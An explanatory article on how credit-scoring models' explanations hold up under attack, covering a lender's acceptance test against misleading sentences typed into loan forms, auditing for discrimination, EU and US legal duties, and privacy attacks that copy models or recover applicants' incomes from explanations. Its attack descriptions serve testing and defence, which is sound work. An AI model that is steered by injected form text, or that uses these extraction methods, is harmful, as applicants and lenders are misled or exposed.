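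A stated reason can be true even if correcting it doesn't change the refusal. The missed payments and the size of the loan might each be enough for a refusal, so correcting only one changes nothing. The bank then has to name both and test them together. A tested statement, such as "with no missed payments and a loan of 9,000 euros, the model would have approved this application", can replace the attribution. It is true of the model even if nobody can say how the model works inside, but it may leave out a reason the bank would like to hide.

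### Auditing for discrimination

For an auditor, the adversary is the model's owner. If the owner can recognise the auditor's queries or substitute another model, attributions alone aren't enough to clear the owner. When the auditor resubmits real applications with only race or sex changed, she should compare the scores as well as the decisions. Popoola and Sheppard describe two applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model's explanations show debt counting more heavily against one of them. Counting changed decisions would miss this difference if both scores were well above the threshold.

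If changing race changes the score and the explanation does not mention race, the auditor should stop relying on the explanations. The auditor can instead use the decision log and access to the model, within the limits already described.

In the United States, the legal value of this evidence has recently changed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group, from its lending regulation effective 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether the courts will accept the change. If they do, a gap in approval rates will carry less weight, and an auditor will have more need to show that the model used race or a deliberate stand-in for it.

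### An acceptance test for a lender

Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to rely on a model's decisions and the reasons it highlights. The adversary is an applicant who wants approval and can type into the form. The bank randomly selects 600 past applications that were not used to build the model, that experienced officers agree should be refused, and that the model refuses. The bank adds one misleading sentence to each, such as the one about the brother who never missed a payment, in the position that most helps the applicant. It also runs each application with a harmless sentence of similar length instead, to measure how much the model's output changes without an attack.

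Before the test, the bank decides what counts as a changed explanation, such as one that loses at least half of the words that officers marked as reasons. It also sets a limit for each harmful outcome, with the strictest limit for the most dangerous one, in which the decision changes but the explanation doesn't.

For each limit, the bank starts by assuming that the model's true failure rate is at or above that limit, and accepts the model only if the test results make this implausible. If the bank instead accepted any model with no proven fault, a test of 20 cases without a failure would be enough, even though the model's true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

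With k failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound p is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

P(X ≤ k | n, p) = 0.05

When there are no failures, this becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 cases, the bound is 0.99%. The table gives invented results for the bank's 600 cases.

| Outcome under attack | Cases | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Limit | Result |
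|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 571 | 95.2% | – | – | – |
| Only the explanation changes | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5% | Pass |
| Both change | 7 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3% | Pass |
| Only the decision changes | 2 | 0.3% | 1.05% | 1% | Fail |

The model fails the test, although only two of the 600 cases went wrong in the most dangerous way. With two failures, the bank would have needed 628 cases to get the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%. It can't now add 28 more, because a tester who decides when to stop after seeing the results will accept bad models more than 5% of the time. The bank needs a new test with a size fixed in advance. Each repeat also gives a bad model another chance to pass. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing each test, and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

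The three limits need no such correction, because the model has to pass all of them. If one of the true rates is above its limit, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all three.

With a small test, the bank is also more likely to reject a good model. If it allows no failures in 300 cases, it will reject a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time. With 913 cases, it can allow four failures and still keep the bound below 1%, and it will accept that model more than 99% of the time.

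These bounds assume independent cases. Testing three misleading sentences in each of 100 applications gives the bank fewer than 300 independent cases. If the sentences in one application always succeed or fail together, it has only 100, and a test without failures gives a bound of 3%. The bound also describes the average applicant. If 60 of 300 applicants are self-employed and none of their cases fails, the bound for self-employed people is about 5%.

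If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of working, an applicant who tries 40 has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank should therefore also run a search with a stated number of attempts, and count a case as failed if any attempt succeeds, but the result will cover only that kind of search. For example, after Zhang, Wang and colleagues adapted the ADV² attack, it mostly evaded the blurring defence, and testing the original attack on more cases would not have predicted this.

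The 571 cases in which nothing changed show stability, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful. The bank should also take the same applications without the added sentences, correct the stated reason in each, and see whether the score changes.

### What the law requires

European and American law require lenders to give reasons, but the provisions barely address attacks. The newest is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the deployer, here the bank rather than the company that built the model, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it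 harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

It is not clear whether a refused applicant can use this right today. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that its model does not yet count as high-risk.

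Existing models may be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Hospitals also have to check which list their system is on, because Article 86 covers emergency patient triage but not a diagnostic model that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

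The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22, summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that let her understand which of her data the system had used and how. Disclosing the algorithm alone is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate, and the rerun test for refused applicants measures this.

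This right covers only solely automated decisions, but a bank can't always avoid it by adding a person at the end of the process. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer seriously considered the application.

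In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The CFPB (2023) told lenders that use AI not to tick a reason on its sample form if that reason was inaccurate or not specific. The CFPB has since withdrawn that guidance (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). It also withdrew an earlier circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the Act, so lenders must still give specific reasons.

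None of these duties expressly requires an explanation to stay the same under attack. The Court's phrase "actually applied" comes closest, because an explanation that an attack has made false would not satisfy it. But the phrase requires accuracy, so a stable false explanation would also fail. Under the AI Act, providers will have to document how they measured a high-risk system's robustness and how they help deployers interpret its output. The list of required documents has these as separate items and does not include a test of the explanations under attack. Article 15, one of the postponed rules, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs. It does not mention explanations, though a regulator might treat an explanation as an output.

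### What an explanation gives away

A lender that explains its decisions also releases information about its model and its customers. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of privacy attacks, covers 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, learn whose records it was trained on, or recover private facts.

A model is easiest to copy when its explanations are gradients. For a linear model, f(x) = w · x + b, the gradient is the list of weights w, so a single explanation reveals everything except the constant b. More complex models take more queries. In one of the studies, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the answer. Explanations that state what would have changed the decision also help attackers, because they mark the boundary between approval and refusal. With 1,000 such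 queries, attackers built a copy that agreed with a model of census incomes about 93% of the time. They recovered some decision trees exactly.

An attacker can also work backwards from somebody's explanation to their data. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of a feature is

φ = w × (x − average)

Suppose each euro of monthly income adds 0.0002 to the score, and the average applicant earns 2,000 euros. If an applicant's letter lists income's contribution as +0.08, his income is 2,000 + 0.08/0.0002 = 2,400 euros. An attacker can estimate the weight and the average from his own applications, and then needs only the letter to calculate the applicant's income. Researchers have recovered data from the explanations given by commercial services at Google, Microsoft and IBM, though less precisely, because real models are rarely linear and the scores are approximate. Even if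 race or sex is removed from the model's inputs, the explanations can still reveal it through related features.

Learning whose records trained a model can be harmful in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, a person's presence in the data reveals their diagnosis. Some attacks infer who was in the data from how much a person's data would have to change to reverse the model's decision. On a dataset of home equity loans, one such attack identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At those rates, about five in six flags would be correct if half the candidates were in the data, but only about one in twenty if one in a hundred were. In several other tests, the same kind of attack did little better than guessing.

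A lender should run the same attack with and without the explanations to measure how much they add to its success. Some improvements that look like leakage from the explanations come from a better attack method, and in one of the studies, much of the gain came without using explanations.

No single defence protects against all three losses. Differentially private training protects the people in the training data by limiting how much any one record can influence the model. An attacker can still copy the model or work out a new applicant's income from that applicant's letter. Adding noise to explanations has mixed results. One combination of clipping, masking and noise reduced leakage about training data by 46.5% to 95%, but a simple disturbance lowered the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point.

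Noise also conflicts with the duty to give accurate reasons, since an applicant who receives a slightly false explanation may correct the wrong thing. The bank would do better to give each verified applicant one exact explanation than to answer unlimited queries with vague ones. It should store and send the letters as carefully as the applications. If the bank believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, under the ruling in C-203/22 it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

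### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should avoid these problems by using models that people can read. She points out that a separate explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and readers can't tell which people those are. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least on structured data such as incomes and criminal records. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as the commercial COMPAS score.

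The first argument is strong against simplified substitutes for a model, such as the rule lists used for fairwashing, but weaker against a tested statement about a single case. A statement like "Without the missed payments, the model would have approved this application" is not meant to reproduce the model, and it can be exactly true.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton defended explanations produced after a model is trained because they let people learn something about an opaque model without giving up its accuracy, though he warned that they can mislead. He also doubted that simple models are always readable, since a weighted sum of hundreds of engineered features can be as hard to follow as a neural network. Readability also does not ensure that people notice mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*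 (2021) that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at spotting its large errors, apparently because they had too much to look at.

Whether a readable model is less accurate depends on the data. VIB, an extractive rationale model and so only partly readable, was about as accurate as the full-context model on unaltered beer reviews but less accurate on SQuAD. For images, a hospital may find no readable model that is accurate enough. It would then have to rely on clinical testing of an opaque model and treat the heat map as a hint.

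A lender has less excuse for using an opaque model, because incomes, debts and payment records are structured data. It should build a points table first and use an opaque model only if that is clearly more accurate on new applicants. Applicants can add up their own scores from a points table, and an auditor can recalculate every decision in the log, so a bank that published a false table would soon be caught. However, publishing the table reveals the whole model, so competitors can use it and applicants can see which false answers would raise their scores.

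The free text on the form still can't be scored with a points table. The bank could have a language model extract facts from the text, such as the number of missed payments, and let a clerk check them against the credit record before the table assigns points. If the model mistook the brother's payment record for the applicant's, the clerk would have one specific entry to correct.
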